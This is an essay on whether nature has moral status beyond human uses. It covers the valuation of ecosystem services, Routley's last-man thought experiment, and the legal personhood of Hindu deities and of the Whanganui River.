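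The zero is only the value of one service to one farm. Ricketts and colleagues had noted that several other coffee farms surrounded the same patches and presumably used the same bees. The forest also stored carbon and cleaned water. And Finca Santa Fe had never owned the forest or paid anyone for the pollination, so the $62,000 had never given the forest's owners a reason to keep it. The switch to pineapple removed a reason for protecting the forest, but that doesn't mean anyone cut it down.

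Scientists who worked on ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, replied to McCauley in *Nature* the same year. Robert Costanza, an ecological economist, argued that estimating what nature is worth to people doesn't mean putting it up for sale, since most of its services are public goods that no market handles well. Walter Reid and colleagues, who had worked on a large United Nations assessment of ecosystems, wrote that these services add to the moral reasons for conservation rather than replace them. Michelle Marvier, Joy Grant and Peter Kareiva warned that if conservationists ignore livelihoods, the poorest people may come to see nature as an economic rival.

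These are good replies to the advice to stop talking about benefits. A forest with five uses is safer than a forest with one, because all five are unlikely to disappear in the same year. But the replies are weaker for a forest whose uses are worth less than its land. Ricketts and colleagues estimated that an area the size of the two patches could earn about $24,000 a year as cattle pasture and about $130,000 under sugar cane, though they cautioned that land still under forest tends to be less suitable for farming. Even while the farm was still growing coffee, then, the forest's pollination alone would have been worth more than the pasture but less than the cane. Shepherd (2006), in *Articles -- economics of coffee pollination*, reported a similar result from Ecuador and Indonesia, where Roland Olschewski and colleagues found that turning forest into cropland would bring in more than its pollination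 was worth.

Even when an economic valuation favours keeping a forest, the result may depend on where people live. *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the example of wetlands, whose flood protection may be worth most near a city that would otherwise flood. If the city's people moved away, much of that value would be lost, even though the wetland would still hold as much water.

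### Does talking about benefits weaken the sense of obligation?

Tribe's second argument concerns the people who defend nature. He imagines someone who feels obliged to protect a wilderness from strip mining. At first she feels for the animals and plants the mine would destroy. She may think that only a compelling reason could justify killing the higher animals, and that some harms, such as radioactive contamination of all the oceans, would be wrong no matter what people gained.

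Then she goes to court, or answers a government survey, and has to say what people would lose. She says that future generations will miss the wildlife and that other parks will get crowded. Officials can now compare the wilderness with the coal, and they put both into dollars to make the comparison look rational. The comparison leaves out her sense that some things should not be traded. Tribe worries that by arguing this way she helps sustain a way of talking that will, in the long run, erode the sense of obligation she started with.

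John Stuart Mill thought that moral feelings grow out of pleasure and pain, but that social pressure keeps them from reverting to self-interest. Tribe thinks this pressure protects duties regarding nature less well, because a forest isn't a member of the human community, and the community may want the coal beneath it.

Unlike the argument from substitutes, this is a causal claim, and Tribe himself says that the methods don't necessarily produce the distortion. Analysts can include any value they like. They can treat "do not damage this canyon" as a fixed constraint and calculate the cost of respecting it, without pretending to know what the canyon is worth. If he is right that obligation wears away in practice, it does so because of how people respond to a certain way of talking, and showing that would require evidence about people.

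Frankel thought the historical evidence supported the opposite view, claiming that humane treatment of animals and concern for natural things had flourished most in countries where "science" and "utility" were most popular. But those countries were also richer, which could explain both, so the comparison is weak evidence.

In *Self-interest and pro-environmental behaviour* (2013), Laurel Evans, Gregory Maio and colleagues had people read about car-sharing and then gave them a chance to recycle paper. Those who had read about its environmental benefits recycled more than a control group. Those who had read that it saves money did not, and neither did those who had read both kinds of reason. The last result counts against the reply that economic reasons simply add to moral ones. But the money message didn't push recycling below the control group's level, so it failed to increase concern for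 the environment but didn't reduce it. The experiment also measured behaviour shortly after reading, whereas Tribe was writing about effects over decades.

There is more research on paying people than on talking to them about benefits. Economists say payment "crowds out" a motive when it weakens it and "crowds in" a motive when it strengthens it. In *Markets and the crowding out of conservation-relevant behavior* (2020), Cinner, Barnes and colleagues accept that market measures can improve conservation, but they cite social science suggesting that markets can also displace other behaviour that conservation may need. Arun Agrawal, Ashwini Chhatre and Elisabeth Gerber found a similar effect in *Motivational Crowding in Sustainable Development Interventions* (2015), a study of a project in the Indian Himalaya. People who received private economic benefits were more likely to move from environmental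 to economic reasons for protecting forests.

Other results count against the worry. In *Experimental evidence on payments for forest commons conservation* (2018), Krister Andersson and colleagues had 1,200 forest users in five tropical countries play a game about harvesting a shared forest. Payments led them to harvest less, and the restraint did not collapse when the payments stopped. Such games last only an afternoon, but a randomised trial in Bolivia tested a real scheme, which gave people goods instead of cash. Tara Grillos and colleagues reported in 2019 that the scheme had strengthened environmental values.

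So payment sometimes weakens other motives and sometimes strengthens them, depending, it seems, on what people receive and whether it goes to individuals or to a group. This is enough to reject the view that any economic reason must corrupt a moral one, but not Tribe's claim, since these studies don't follow a society for decades while it changes how it talks about nature. His more modest complaint that economic language leaves things out has better support. *Why Exchange Values are Not Environmental Values* (2018), a study of landowners in Costa Rica's Bellbird Biological Corridor, found that only a small subset of the values behind sustainable land use matched the monetary exchange value of ecosystem services.

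If the erosion is real, people stop recognising nature's moral status and perhaps stop protecting nature, but the status itself remains. Tribe's first argument is therefore the more serious one for anyone who thinks moral status depends on what people want, because then no status is left to recognise once the wants have gone.

### Sagoff's argument from culture

Tribe's remedy was to recognise legal rights in natural objects. The philosopher Mark Sagoff rejected that idea but agreed that human wants were a poor basis for protecting nature. In *On Preserving the Natural Environment* (1974), he treats Krieger's article as an accidental refutation of the whole utilitarian case for nature. He tells of a man in Oklahoma City who got sick of watering his lawn and replaced it with artificial turf and phony shrubs for $7,000. The neighbours thought he was crazy until a drought killed every lawn but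 his. Sagoff says the man was right if comfort and cost are what matter.

Sagoff looks for a better reason in what nature expresses. He thinks that calling a mountain noble or a river free is metaphorical but can still be true or false. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, he says that a thing expresses a quality if it has that quality metaphorically and is also an example of it, in the way a tailor's sample is an example of the cloth. People learn what freedom or power is partly from such examples and use them to recognise new cases, so replacing the examples changes our understanding of the quality. He thinks a nation's literature and art, not its advertising, determine which qualities natural things express.

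He concludes from this that Americans are obliged to protect the natural environments that express the qualities their culture has respected. He doesn't think the obligation has to benefit anyone. But it is still an indirect duty, since he describes it as owed to the nation's cultural tradition, its history and "therefore, to ourselves".

He anticipated the obvious objection and attributed it to an imaginary developer who wants to build a ski resort in a national park. The developer says that times have changed and few people read the old books. Americans now associate freedom with a stick shift, power with a detergent, and the freshness of a mountain stream with a brand of menthol cigarettes. The developer argues that people could afford natural symbols when nature was plentiful, but should switch to cheaper ones now that it is scarce.

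Sagoff has a fairly strong answer to this. A change in taste doesn't change how Melville portrayed the sea in *Moby-Dick*, and in 2100 it will still be true that nineteenth-century Americans found the sublime in mountains. History is therefore a steadier basis for protecting nature than people's wants, because advertisers can't alter history. The developer is also wrong to think he is offering the same freedom in a different form, because on Sagoff's theory, people who learned about freedom from breakfast food would have learned about something other than freedom.

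But a culture's past admiration for mountains doesn't by itself oblige anyone to keep them. Sagoff connects that history to a present duty through what people respect now. People must protect natural environments, he writes, "insofar as we respect the qualities they express". If Americans stopped respecting fierceness and independence altogether and came to respect comfort instead, the mountains would still express the old qualities, but the condition for the duty would no longer hold. Sagoff could drop the condition and say that a nation must be faithful to its past whatever it now respects. He would then have to explain why, since nations have also cherished things they were right to give up, including some celebrated in good literature.

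Sagoff more or less concedes the point near the end of the article. "But nothing is sacred; everything changes", he writes, asking only that such changes not come at the whim of a developer. That is a reasonable demand about who gets to change a culture and how fast, but a slow, democratic change could still end the duty, and his argument would give no grounds for objecting on the forest's behalf. The argument also depends on each country's culture. If a forest lies in two countries and only one has a tradition of wilderness writing, Sagoff's reason covers only the part in that country.

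### Norton's considered preferences

The American philosopher Bryan Norton thought that defenders of nature could keep appealing to human values if they were more careful about which ones they counted. In *Environmental Ethics and Weak Anthropocentrism* (1984), he distinguishes two kinds of preference. A felt preference is any desire that an experience can satisfy, at least for a while, such as wanting a green view from the car. A considered preference is one that a person would express after careful deliberation, including a judgment that it fits a world view she has good reason to hold. That world view includes sound science and moral and aesthetic ideals she can defend.

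Tribe attacked what Norton calls strong anthropocentrism, which explains all value by felt preferences. Weak anthropocentrism also counts the ideals behind considered preferences, and Norton thinks this gives nature a much better defence. If people have reason to accept an ideal of living in harmony with nature, they can criticise a desire to pave a valley even when nearly everyone has it. Nature also has value because it can help people form better values, besides satisfying the desires they already have. Someone who spends time in a forest, for example, may come to see that some of her desires were shallow.

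This is a good reply to Krieger. Suppose a company advertises plastic trees until a whole town prefers them. The town's felt preferences have changed, but the advertisements gave nobody a new fact or reason, so the townspeople would presumably still want the same things after careful thought. If a considered preference for real trees was the reason to protect the town's wood, that reason still holds after the campaign, as it would after most changes of fashion or a fall in the price of coffee.

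It is less clear that considered preferences would still protect the wood if people's ideals changed. Krieger could pass Norton's test. A planner might know all the relevant ecology, think hard about it, and still conclude that a city should buy plastic trees and spend the savings on poor families. If Norton counts this preference as equal to any other considered preference, the wood's protection depends on which ideals people hold. Otherwise, he would have to say that the planner's ideals are less well supported than those of someone who would keep the wood.

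If he takes the second course, it matters what supports the better ideals. A culture's admiration for forests isn't enough, because cultures change. Facts about the forest might be enough, for instance that it is alive and that nobody made it, since they don't vary with anyone's attitudes. But if those facts are good reasons to want the forest to survive, then they seem to be what justifies protecting it, and the considered preference is mainly evidence that people have noticed them.

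Norton's best option is probably to appeal to facts about human beings. If people can't form good values without some contact with wild nature, that would be a human-centred reason to protect it, whatever they currently liked. This argument needs psychological evidence. It also needs an independent idea of which values are good, or else "better values" will just mean the ones that forests happen to produce. And it would again face the argument from substitutes, because the real wilderness would be replaceable if a well-made artificial one could teach the same lessons.

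Even at its most stable, this reason would protect the forest for people's sake, and the forest itself would have no moral status. Norton saw that as an advantage, because it spares environmentalists from defending the idea that nature has value independent of human beings. He later predicted that people who believe in such value and people who take a long and careful view of human interests would support much the same policies. His prediction may well hold while there are future generations to consider, but it would fail for the last person on Earth, a case Richard Routley described in 1973.

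## The last person on Earth: nature with no humans left to value it

Routley, an Australian philosopher who later took the surname Sylvan, presented the last man case in a conference paper, *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* One man has survived the collapse of the world system, and he goes about "eliminating, as far as he can, every living thing, animal or plant" (quoted in Lamb 2018, *The Last Man*). Routley adds that the man may do this painlessly. Nobody else is alive or ever will be, so he harms no other person, but Routley thought he still acts wrongly.

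Routley meant the last man as a counterexample to a principle he found in a 1972 book on economic growth. Under this principle, people may do what they wish as long as they don't harm others and are unlikely to harm themselves irreparably. The last man obeys the principle, which Routley called basic human chauvinism and thought was at the core of Western ethics.

When Finca Santa Fe stopped growing coffee, other farms nearby presumably still used the forest's bees, but in Routley's story there are no other farms. Nobody needs the forest's water or scenery, and nobody will grieve for it. Norton's defence of nature relied on future generations, and there will be none. If the last man kills painlessly, he avoids the animals' suffering, which would be a reason to spare them but not the trees. He might still ruin his own surroundings, but Lamb notes that he could arrange for the destruction to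 start shortly after his death.

The last man seems to destroy things wantonly, and a reader might condemn him for that motive alone. Routley therefore added a second case, about a last generation. These people are very numerous, and they know they are the last because radiation has made everyone infertile. They humanely kill every wild animal, clear the seas of fish, farm all the arable land intensively, and turn the remaining forests into quarries or plantations. They may do this because they believe it is the way to salvation, to meet reasonable needs, or even to keep people busy so that they worry less about extinction. Routley thought that they, too, behave badly.

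This version also tests the idea that people are stewards of the Earth. A steward must not wilfully destroy natural resources, but the last people put them to use. When the American philosopher J. Baird Callicott retold the story in 1979, he had the last generation act out of bitterness. Lamb points out that this brings back the bad motive Routley had removed.

The last man gets almost nothing from what he does, whereas the last people get food and work. To condemn the last people, a reader has to think that wild animals and forests matter enough to outweigh those benefits. Someone who is sure that the last man acts wrongly may reasonably be less sure that the last people do.

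### From the story to a conclusion

Lamb sets out Routley's reasoning as a simple argument, which in terms of human-centred ethics goes like this:

1. If human-centred ethics is the whole of ethics, the last man may destroy every living thing.
2. He may not.
3. So human-centred ethics is not the whole of ethics.

The argument is valid. If both premises are true, human-centred ethics is incomplete, though it may be right about what people owe one another. The argument would also refute the view that people owe nothing regarding a forest once every human-centred reason has gone. That view assumes that there are no other grounds for owing anything, but the last man's act could hardly be wrong if only human-centred reasons had ever counted against it.

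Routley considered amending the freedom principle to also forbid acts that would harm other people if they were there, but he called this "none too adequate". The amended principle would forbid the last man from poisoning a river that people could have drunk from, but it might not protect a forest full of disease-carrying insects, like the one Frankel imagined.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the last man wrongs the trees. Routley's 1973 paper says that an environmental ethic need not give trees rights, since it can be wrong to mutilate a tree without the tree having a right against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002), Routley explained why the act is wrong by appealing to the intrinsic value of natural things, meaning value they have apart from their usefulness. Lamb finds no mention of intrinsic value in the 1973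 paper. The idea appears in later work that Routley wrote with the philosopher Val Routley, where they say that the last man destroys things of value.

The philosopher H. J. McCloskey had made a similar point in 1965. He thought the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting, but that this would not be a duty to the painting. The same might be true of a forest. If so, human-centred ethics would be incomplete, but the forest would still have no moral status.

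### Why the act seems wrong

Don Mannison, an early critic who called himself a human chauvinist "for the time being", accepted the first premise but not the second. He asked what one could say to people who didn't find the last man's act wrong. Even if a survey showed that most people do, that wouldn't make them right. Philosophers have continued to criticise the argument, as Peterson and Sandin did in *The last man argument revisited* (2013).

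In *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, Altshuler reports that many of his students see nothing wrong in most of the cases. He also gives three reasons for caution about the reaction of those who do see something wrong. The reaction might be a psychological response with no moral authority. Readers may be unable to stop thinking about future generations, even when the story rules them out. And the act might seem wrong in a way that isn't moral, just as taking apart an old car can feel wrong even after one has thought about the feeling and found it ridiculous.

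Carruthers defended his story of Astrid and the cat by saying that people's responses to imaginary cases are real. But a real response can have a cause that the story was meant to exclude. A reader who loves forests, and has only known a world where burning one hurts somebody, may carry that attachment into the story. Readers may also be reacting to the deaths of the animals, the loss of the plants, or the character of a man who would destroy them, all of which are present in Routley's original case.

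### Only plants, then only rocks

The animals are the easiest to remove from the case. Supposing that they are killed painlessly isn't enough, because a painless death still deprives an animal of the rest of its life. If Korsgaard is right that people owe duties to animals themselves, the original case already has victims, and we can explain why the act is wrong without mentioning the trees. The original case can therefore show at most that human-centred ethics leaves something out, and that may be only the animals.

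Suppose instead that a disease has killed every animal, and the last man is about to burn the last forest. Suppose also that no creature able to feel anything will ever evolve again, so the fire can't deprive future animals. If burning the forest is still wrong, no creature's experience except his own can explain why.

In *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (1983), the American moral philosopher Thomas Hill imagines a critic who holds the opposing view. The critic spends his holidays hiking in the Sierras and photographing wildflowers, but says that once no creature with feelings is left, "we might as well blow up all plant life as well". Hill disagrees with the critic's attitude but doesn't think plants have claims. Things can be good for a plant, and a plant can thrive or be killed, but he thinks this gives it no morally relevant interests, because it doesn't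 suffer, enjoy or want anything.

In a third version there are no plants either. The last man, just as idle as before, can blow up a sandstone canyon as old and beautiful as the forest was. If this seems exactly as wrong as burning the forest, then burning the forest probably isn't wrong because the forest is alive. The man's character or the loss of beauty would explain both judgments, and the plants-only case would give little support to the idea that plants have a moral claim.

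If burning the forest seems wrong and blowing up the canyon doesn't, the best explanation may be that the trees were alive. This pair of judgments is probably the strongest support the thought experiment can give to the view that trees have a moral claim of their own. It isn't conclusive, because people may just be fonder of trees than of rocks.

Some philosophers have thought that even lifeless things can matter without anyone to see them. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that no human being could ever visit, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. But by 1912 he thought that nothing could be good in itself without some feeling or consciousness. Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, suggested in 1974 that if humanity were going to die out next Christmas Day, anyone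 who cared about art would also regret the destruction of some great works that day. Lamb doubts that many people would feel this regret.

Altshuler uses Picasso's *Guernica* to explain why judgments about the last man might not help environmentalists. It seems objectionable for the last man to deface the painting. If hunting whales to extinction is wrong in the same way, then either paintings have moral standing, which is more than environmentalists need, or whales matter only as paintings do, which is far too weak a claim for environmentalists' purposes.

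### What sort of person would do it?

Hill recalls a wealthy man who bought a house with a garden and a huge old avocado tree. He wanted more sun and didn't want to mow the grass, so he cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. It was his property, but Hill wondered what sort of person would do that. Hill suggests asking the same question about people who would level a redwood grove, instead of trying to prove that they violate a right or destroy something with intrinsic value.

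Hill gives the example of a grandson who pretends to be devoted to his grandmother for her money and secretly spits on her grave. The spitting may hurt nobody, but we learn something about him from it. Hill thinks that indifference to plants and landscapes usually shows ignorance, self-importance, or a reluctance to accept that one is a natural creature, and that people have to overcome these faults to become properly humble.

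The critic replies that this begs the question. If humility means giving things the importance they really have, he lacks it only if forests are important, which he denies. Hill's answer is psychological. To become less self-important, a person has to learn to care about something besides what affects her and her circle, and she is likely to learn this partly from nature. Someone who sees every forest as a resource has probably not learned it.

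Hill also has an answer for the hiker who would blow up all the plants. People commonly come to cherish what they enjoy, and then they want it to survive even when it is of no more use to them, which is why they keep mementos. A person who never cherishes what has enriched his life may also find it hard to be grateful to other people. But people owe nothing to an old concert ticket they cherish, and Hill doesn't claim that they owe anything to the trees.

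Hill grants that the connections are not logically necessary, that there may be exceptions, and that he has not shown indifference to nature to be blameworthy in itself. So he plausibly explains why the last man seems repellent, but doesn't give a reason why every last man must leave the forest standing. His explanation also seems to miss many possible last people, who might love the woods and cut them down with regret because they need the land. And part of Hill's concern is how a person will treat others, which no longer matters when there are no others. On his account, as with Kant's man and his dog, the fault is in the person, and the forest has no claim.

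### Obligations that come from being human

Other philosophers go further than Hill and say that the last man does act wrongly, because an ethics built on human nature or human virtue can forbid what he does. If they are right, the first premise of Routley's argument is false. Svoboda (2016), in *Duties Regarding Nature*, cites John O'Neill, who argues that a traditional Aristotelian ethic can condemn the last man for his vices. Svoboda concludes that the intuition gives only weak support to Routley's call for a new ethic.

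Svoboda defends a version of Kant's argument that cruelty to animals breaches a duty to oneself. His version also covers plants, because he thinks one can harm any organism by keeping it from flourishing in its own way. Because the last man owes this duty to himself, it applies even when nobody else exists. Kant extended the argument even to beautiful lifeless things, such as crystals, so the same kind of duty might protect the canyon.

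Altshuler calls views like these constitutive. They trace the limits that nature places on human action to features of human beings that make them, or their obligations, what they are. He contrasts them with extrinsic views, which trace those limits to nature itself, for instance to its rights or intrinsic value. A constitutive view doesn't have to explain how value could exist without anyone to value it, but it must show that being human involves some concern for nature. Altshuler doubts that the usual appeals to virtue show this.

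Ancient Aristotelian ethics holds that virtues make a person's own life go better. Altshuler asks how caring about rainforests in Brazil does this for someone who never leaves the city, since it mainly gives her more to worry about. He also doubts that gratitude fits nature, because gratitude responds to intentions and a forest has none. If John helps you move house, for example, you may feel less grateful on learning that he came only to get closer to your friend Jamie.

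Altshuler proposes that people have direct obligations only to human beings, but also an indirect obligation to experience nature as obligating them. The last man would violate this indirect obligation if he looked at the forest and felt free to do anything he liked with it.

If a constitutive view can link the duty to human nature, the duty would be much more secure than the wants that Krieger hoped to reshape. It would bind people in a culture that had stopped caring about forests, because it wouldn't depend on what they cared about. But it would still not be owed to the forest, even though Altshuler proposes that people ought to feel bound by the forest.

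### Valuing a future without valuers

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Elliot suggested a way for value to depend on people and still outlast them. Suppose Routley wants stands of mountain ash to exist in 2078. On some utilitarian theories, fulfilling people's desires is what matters, even if they are not around to enjoy it. If the trees are standing in 2078, they satisfy Routley's desire even if he is dead. More generally, Elliot thought a thing can have value at a time when nobody exists, as long as somebody values it at some time.

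Lamb agrees that anyone who bases value on valuing needs a theory of this kind to criticise the last man. If things had value only while a valuer was present, a wasteland would be no worse than a forest after his death. Elliot's version also means that a thing doesn't lose its value merely because people later lose interest in it. This is an advantage over ordinary appeals to what people want, since the past doesn't change.

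But appealing to what people wanted in the past does not protect a forest that nobody ever values. It must also weigh conflicting desires, including those of the last man, who wants the forest gone and would get his wish even if it burned after his death. Routley objected that the survival of the blue whale should not depend on "what humans know or what they see on television", and that objection applies to past tastes as well as present ones. And if the last man ought to spare the mountain ash because Routley wanted it to survive, the reason is Routley's desire, so he owes nothing to the trees.

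In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley wanted to keep some connection between value and valuers without making human interests decisive. They examine the argument that values depend on human interests because values depend on how valuers rank things, valuers rank things according to their own interests, and valuers are human. They reject the premise about interests. A person can choose to care about something that doesn't benefit her, such as a wilderness she works to save but never expects to see. One could call her concern for the wilderness an interest of hers, but then the conclusion would mean only that values depend on what people value.

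They conclude that a thing can be valuable in itself even if its value is not independent of all valuing. According to *The Modal Last Man* (2011), a report of a talk by Lamb, Routley's answer to his own case was that value needs no actual valuer. Value could still depend on possible valuers, but a possible valuer might prefer asphalt to a forest. The Routleys speak of "appropriate" valuers. If valuers are appropriate because they see what is good about a forest, then facts about the forest seem to justify their valuing it, as they justified Norton's considered preferences. The forest would then matter for its own sake, but perhaps only in the way a painting does.

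### A claim of the trees' own

The last man can wrong the trees only if he owes them something directly. The American philosopher Paul Taylor defended biocentrism, the view that people have direct duties to all living things. On this view, every tree that burns in the plants-only case is a victim. The claim also holds over time, because a tree's good doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about it. The trees would keep their moral status even after the last man died and nobody was left to have duties, because Warren's definition requires only that moral agents *can* have obligations toward them.

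Biocentrism holds that each tree has a moral claim, but this does not establish that the forest as a whole has one. The American philosopher Holmes Rolston argued that species have value of their own, usually more than their individual members do. It would still take a separate argument to show that one can wrong a species or a forest.

Svoboda objects to Taylor that such duties would conflict constantly. Parents have to feed their children, and that usually means killing plants or animals. Taylor proposed principles for deciding which duty comes first, but Svoboda thinks such principles are often ad hoc. Altshuler doubts that value outside human beings can by itself limit what humans may do, and mentions plague bacteria. Bacteria are alive and can do well or badly, so if being alive is enough for moral consideration, the last man owes something even to the bacteria he kills when he cleans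 a wound. A biocentrist can reply that the last man owes them very little and that his health easily outweighs it. But a biocentrist also has to explain why a good that no creature feels should create duties for anyone, and the intuition about the last man doesn't explain that.

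## A ruined temple and a river: legal persons created by a culture's beliefs

Under biocentrism, a tree has moral status because it is alive, but a ruined temple has none, and a river probably has none beyond that of the things living in it. Yet courts and parliaments have treated temples, idols and rivers as persons, usually because a group of people held them sacred.

Legal personhood is a set of powers granted by law, mainly to own property and go to court. Companies have it too, so it doesn't prove that its holder has moral status. But it can continue to protect its holder after the beliefs behind it have faded, because an institution with few believers can still run on records and officials.

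### The bronze from Pathur

In 1982 Robert Borden, chairman of the Canadian company Bumper Development Corporation, bought a bronze statue of the Hindu god Siva as Nataraja, the lord of the dance. Hinduism Today's *British Courts Free Siva Icon* (1991) gives the price as US$500,000 and describes the statue as three feet high and a thousand years old. Borden took it to the British Museum for restoration, and Scotland Yard impounded it as stolen.

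The statue came from Pathur in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where a medieval temple lay in ruins. Worship there had stopped long before. Somebody had buried the bronze, probably to hide it from invaders. The magazine reported that smugglers broke into the temple and took it, but the English courts accepted the account that a labourer dug it up near the ruins in 1976.

Bumper sued to get the statue back from the police. The Indian side put forward several rival claimants, including the ruined temple itself, which had a human representative. Another was a linga, a stone emblem of Siva found at the site.

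The trial judge, Mr Justice Kennedy, decided for the Indian side in 1988. *hard to know what to title this one* (Tieken 2016), a post to a mailing list for scholars of India, quotes the historian Richard Davis's summary of the ruling. The god Siva could not be a party in an English court, which does not admit supreme beings. But Siva "as a juristic person embodying the temple founder's pious intention" had a better claim to the bronze than Bumper did. A juristic person is a legal person that isn't a human being. Kennedy therefore didn't have to decide whether Siva exists, or whether anyone still worshipped him in Pathur.

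He relied on an older line of cases, including a 1925 ruling in which the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for British India, confirmed that a Hindu idol can sue and be sued. Bumper's lawyers objected that the Queen was the highest power in England and that her nation was Christian. Kennedy replied that English courts already let Hindus swear oaths by their own supreme being, so for the sake of tolerance they could hardly refuse to help a foundation that promoted the same religion.

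Bumper appealed and lost in 1991. In the Court of Appeal's decision, *Bumper Development Corporation Ltd v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, Lord Justice Purchas admitted that the claimant was an odd one. English law reserves legal personality for human beings and for organised groups of them, such as companies, and here was a party that was "on one view" not much more than "a pile of stones". The court got past this in three steps:

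1. English courts treat foreign law as a matter of fact, which expert witnesses establish. The evidence was that Indian law recognises such a temple as a legal person.
2. Under the principle of comity, courts respect the legal arrangements of other countries where they reasonably can.
3. So the temple could sue in England, even though an English court would not have recognised a temple in England as a litigant in its own right.

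The temple at Pathur had legal standing because somebody had founded it for a religious purpose and Indian law still gave effect to that purpose. Nobody had to show that the stones were sacred or that villagers missed the statue. Elliot's idea that a past desire can still give a forest value is similar, since the founder's intention can no longer change. Unlike Elliot's forest, though, the temple had a legal system that kept the old intention in force.

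It's less clear how much loss of belief this arrangement could survive. Worship had ended at Pathur, but Hinduism still had hundreds of millions of followers, and Bhasker Ghorpade, the Hindu barrister on the temple's side, told Hinduism Today that he planned to raise money to restore the building. The magazine also reported that the temple's solicitors speculated that the ruling might cover other artefacts traceable to an active place of worship. It would probably not cover the Elgin Marbles, because nobody practises the ancient Greek religion any more. Strictly applied, the test of an active place of worship would have excluded Pathur too. The case shows that a legal person can outlast belief in one village while the religion survives elsewhere.

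### Ayodhya and the founder's purpose

In a much more dangerous dispute, India's Supreme Court had to explain what sort of legal person a deity is. In *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs v. Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019), five judges decided who owned 1,500 square yards of land in the town of Ayodhya. Many Hindus believe the god Ram was born there. A mosque, the Babri Masjid, stood on the land until a crowd destroyed it in 1992. Hindus and Muslims had brought five suits over the site between 1950 and 1989, and the plaintiffs in the last one included both the deity and the birthplace.

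A passage from the judgment, quoted in Open's *The Eternity of the Deity*, traces the doctrine to English judges in nineteenth-century India, who had to apply Hindu law to land that people had dedicated to temples and idols. Human managers looked after the land, and some ran it badly or disposed of it. If the idol owned the land, a manager couldn't treat it as his own. So from the start, the doctrine had a practical use that people could appreciate without believing in the god.

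Extracts in *Legal Interpretations from Ayodhya Verdict Part 7* (2023) show the court's reasoning that when a person gives property for a religious purpose, such as the worship of a particular deity, the law makes that "pious purpose" a legal person, which owns the property. If the gift is to an idol, the idol is the purpose's "material representation". The legal person is therefore the purpose, not the physical statue, and it still exists if the statue is broken or stolen, just as a company still exists if its headquarters burns down.

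A judge in the lower court had taken a different view. According to The Caravan's *False Idols*, when the Allahabad High Court divided the site among three parties in 2010, Justice Sharma ruled that after consecration or long worship "there is no difference" between an idol and its deity. On his view the stone becomes a god, which a court is badly placed to confirm. The Supreme Court's view requires only that somebody once made a gift for a purpose.

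That difference explains why the Supreme Court refused to make the birthplace a legal person. Nobody had endowed the land in the required way. The argument for its personality was that devotees believed it was divine, and the judges found that without this belief the land had no feature a court could recognise as evidence of a god's presence. As Prakash reported in India's *Tribune*, they also noted that making the land a person would wipe out every rival claim to own it "purely on the basis of the faith and belief of the devotees". *The Hindu* quotes their worry that a court would have no objective way to decide which beliefs were significant enough. People outside the faith might lose their property because of a belief they didn't share and couldn't challenge.

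Despite this refusal, the court accepted the deity Ram as a legal person, awarded the site for a temple, and ordered that Muslims receive five acres elsewhere for a mosque. But it distinguished between two ways a culture might create a legal person. An endowment can create one because it leaves something outsiders can check, while belief alone is not enough, at least for land. LiveLaw reports that in a separate case, the Allahabad High Court dismissed a suit brought on a deity's behalf because nobody had installed the idol and the supposed endowment was a private gift.

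A legal person of this kind can survive a long interruption in worship. Verdictum describes a temple in Tamil Nadu that stayed shut for ten years because two communities, the Pillaimar and the Pallar, were in conflict, first over an "untouchability wall" and later over forms of worship. In 2024 Justice G. R. Swaminathan of the Madras High Court held that the authorities could not keep it sealed to preserve law and order. He reasoned that the law treats the idol as a living person, that closing its temple without the customary rites amounts to imprisoning it, and that even prisoners are fed.

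Here the judge, Swaminathan, went beyond the idea that a purpose can own property and spoke of the deity as deprived in the way a hungry prisoner is. If the deity exists and minds the neglect, he described a real wrong to it. If not, the worshippers were the ones who lost something, and the talk of imprisonment was a vivid way of protecting them. Because the legal rule is the same in either case, nobody can infer from it whether the idol has moral status.

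### The Whanganui River

Unlike an endowment, the Whanganui River has no founder. It flows from the mountains of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea, and its legal personality came out of a long grievance against the Crown. The background to the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* lists actions the Crown took in gaining control of the river, such as removing minerals and traditional structures and diverting the headwaters for hydroelectric power. On 5 August 2014, the Crown and Whanganui Iwi, the Māori tribal people of the river, signed a deed to settle their claims. Parliament enacted the deed three years later.

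Section 12 of the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* recognises Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole" comprising the river "from the mountains to the sea", with "all its physical and metaphysical elements". Section 14 makes it a legal person, with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities" of one. Tribe had proposed legal rights for natural objects in 1974, but Parliament gave the river liabilities as well.

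The description of the river as a living whole is a Māori one. Gerrard Albert, a spokesman for Whanganui Iwi, told the Whanganui Chronicle that his people had always seen the river as "a single living being", including its banks, waters, fish, plants and *mauri*, or life force. Section 13 lists four "intrinsic values" that express this understanding. One is a Māori saying that translates as "I am the River and the River is me". Parliament explains that this means the river's tribes have an inalienable connection with Te Awa Tupua and a "responsibility to" it, which is the language of a direct duty. Another value concerns what the river does for people, as a source of "spiritual and physical sustenance".

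Parliament stated in its own voice, not just as a report of Māori belief, that the river is a living whole. But whether that statement is true doesn't depend on Parliament's vote. If Albert is right, the river was a living being throughout the years when the law treated its bed as Crown property, and the Act corrected the law's failure to recognise this. If he is wrong, the Act still honours a people's relationship with their river, and its grounds are human-centred. Either reason could lead New Zealanders to support the law, and probably both did.

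The river needs people to act for it, and the Act provides several bodies of them:

| Body | Who serves on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Te Pou Tupua | Two people: one whom the iwi with interests in the river nominate and one whom the Crown nominates | Acts as the river's "human face", speaks for it and looks after its land |
| Te Karewao | Three people whom the iwi trustees, other iwi and local councils appoint | Advises Te Pou Tupua |
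| Te Kōpuka | Up to 17 representatives of iwi, councils, government, environmental groups, tourism, farming and other users | Writes and reviews a strategy for the river's health |

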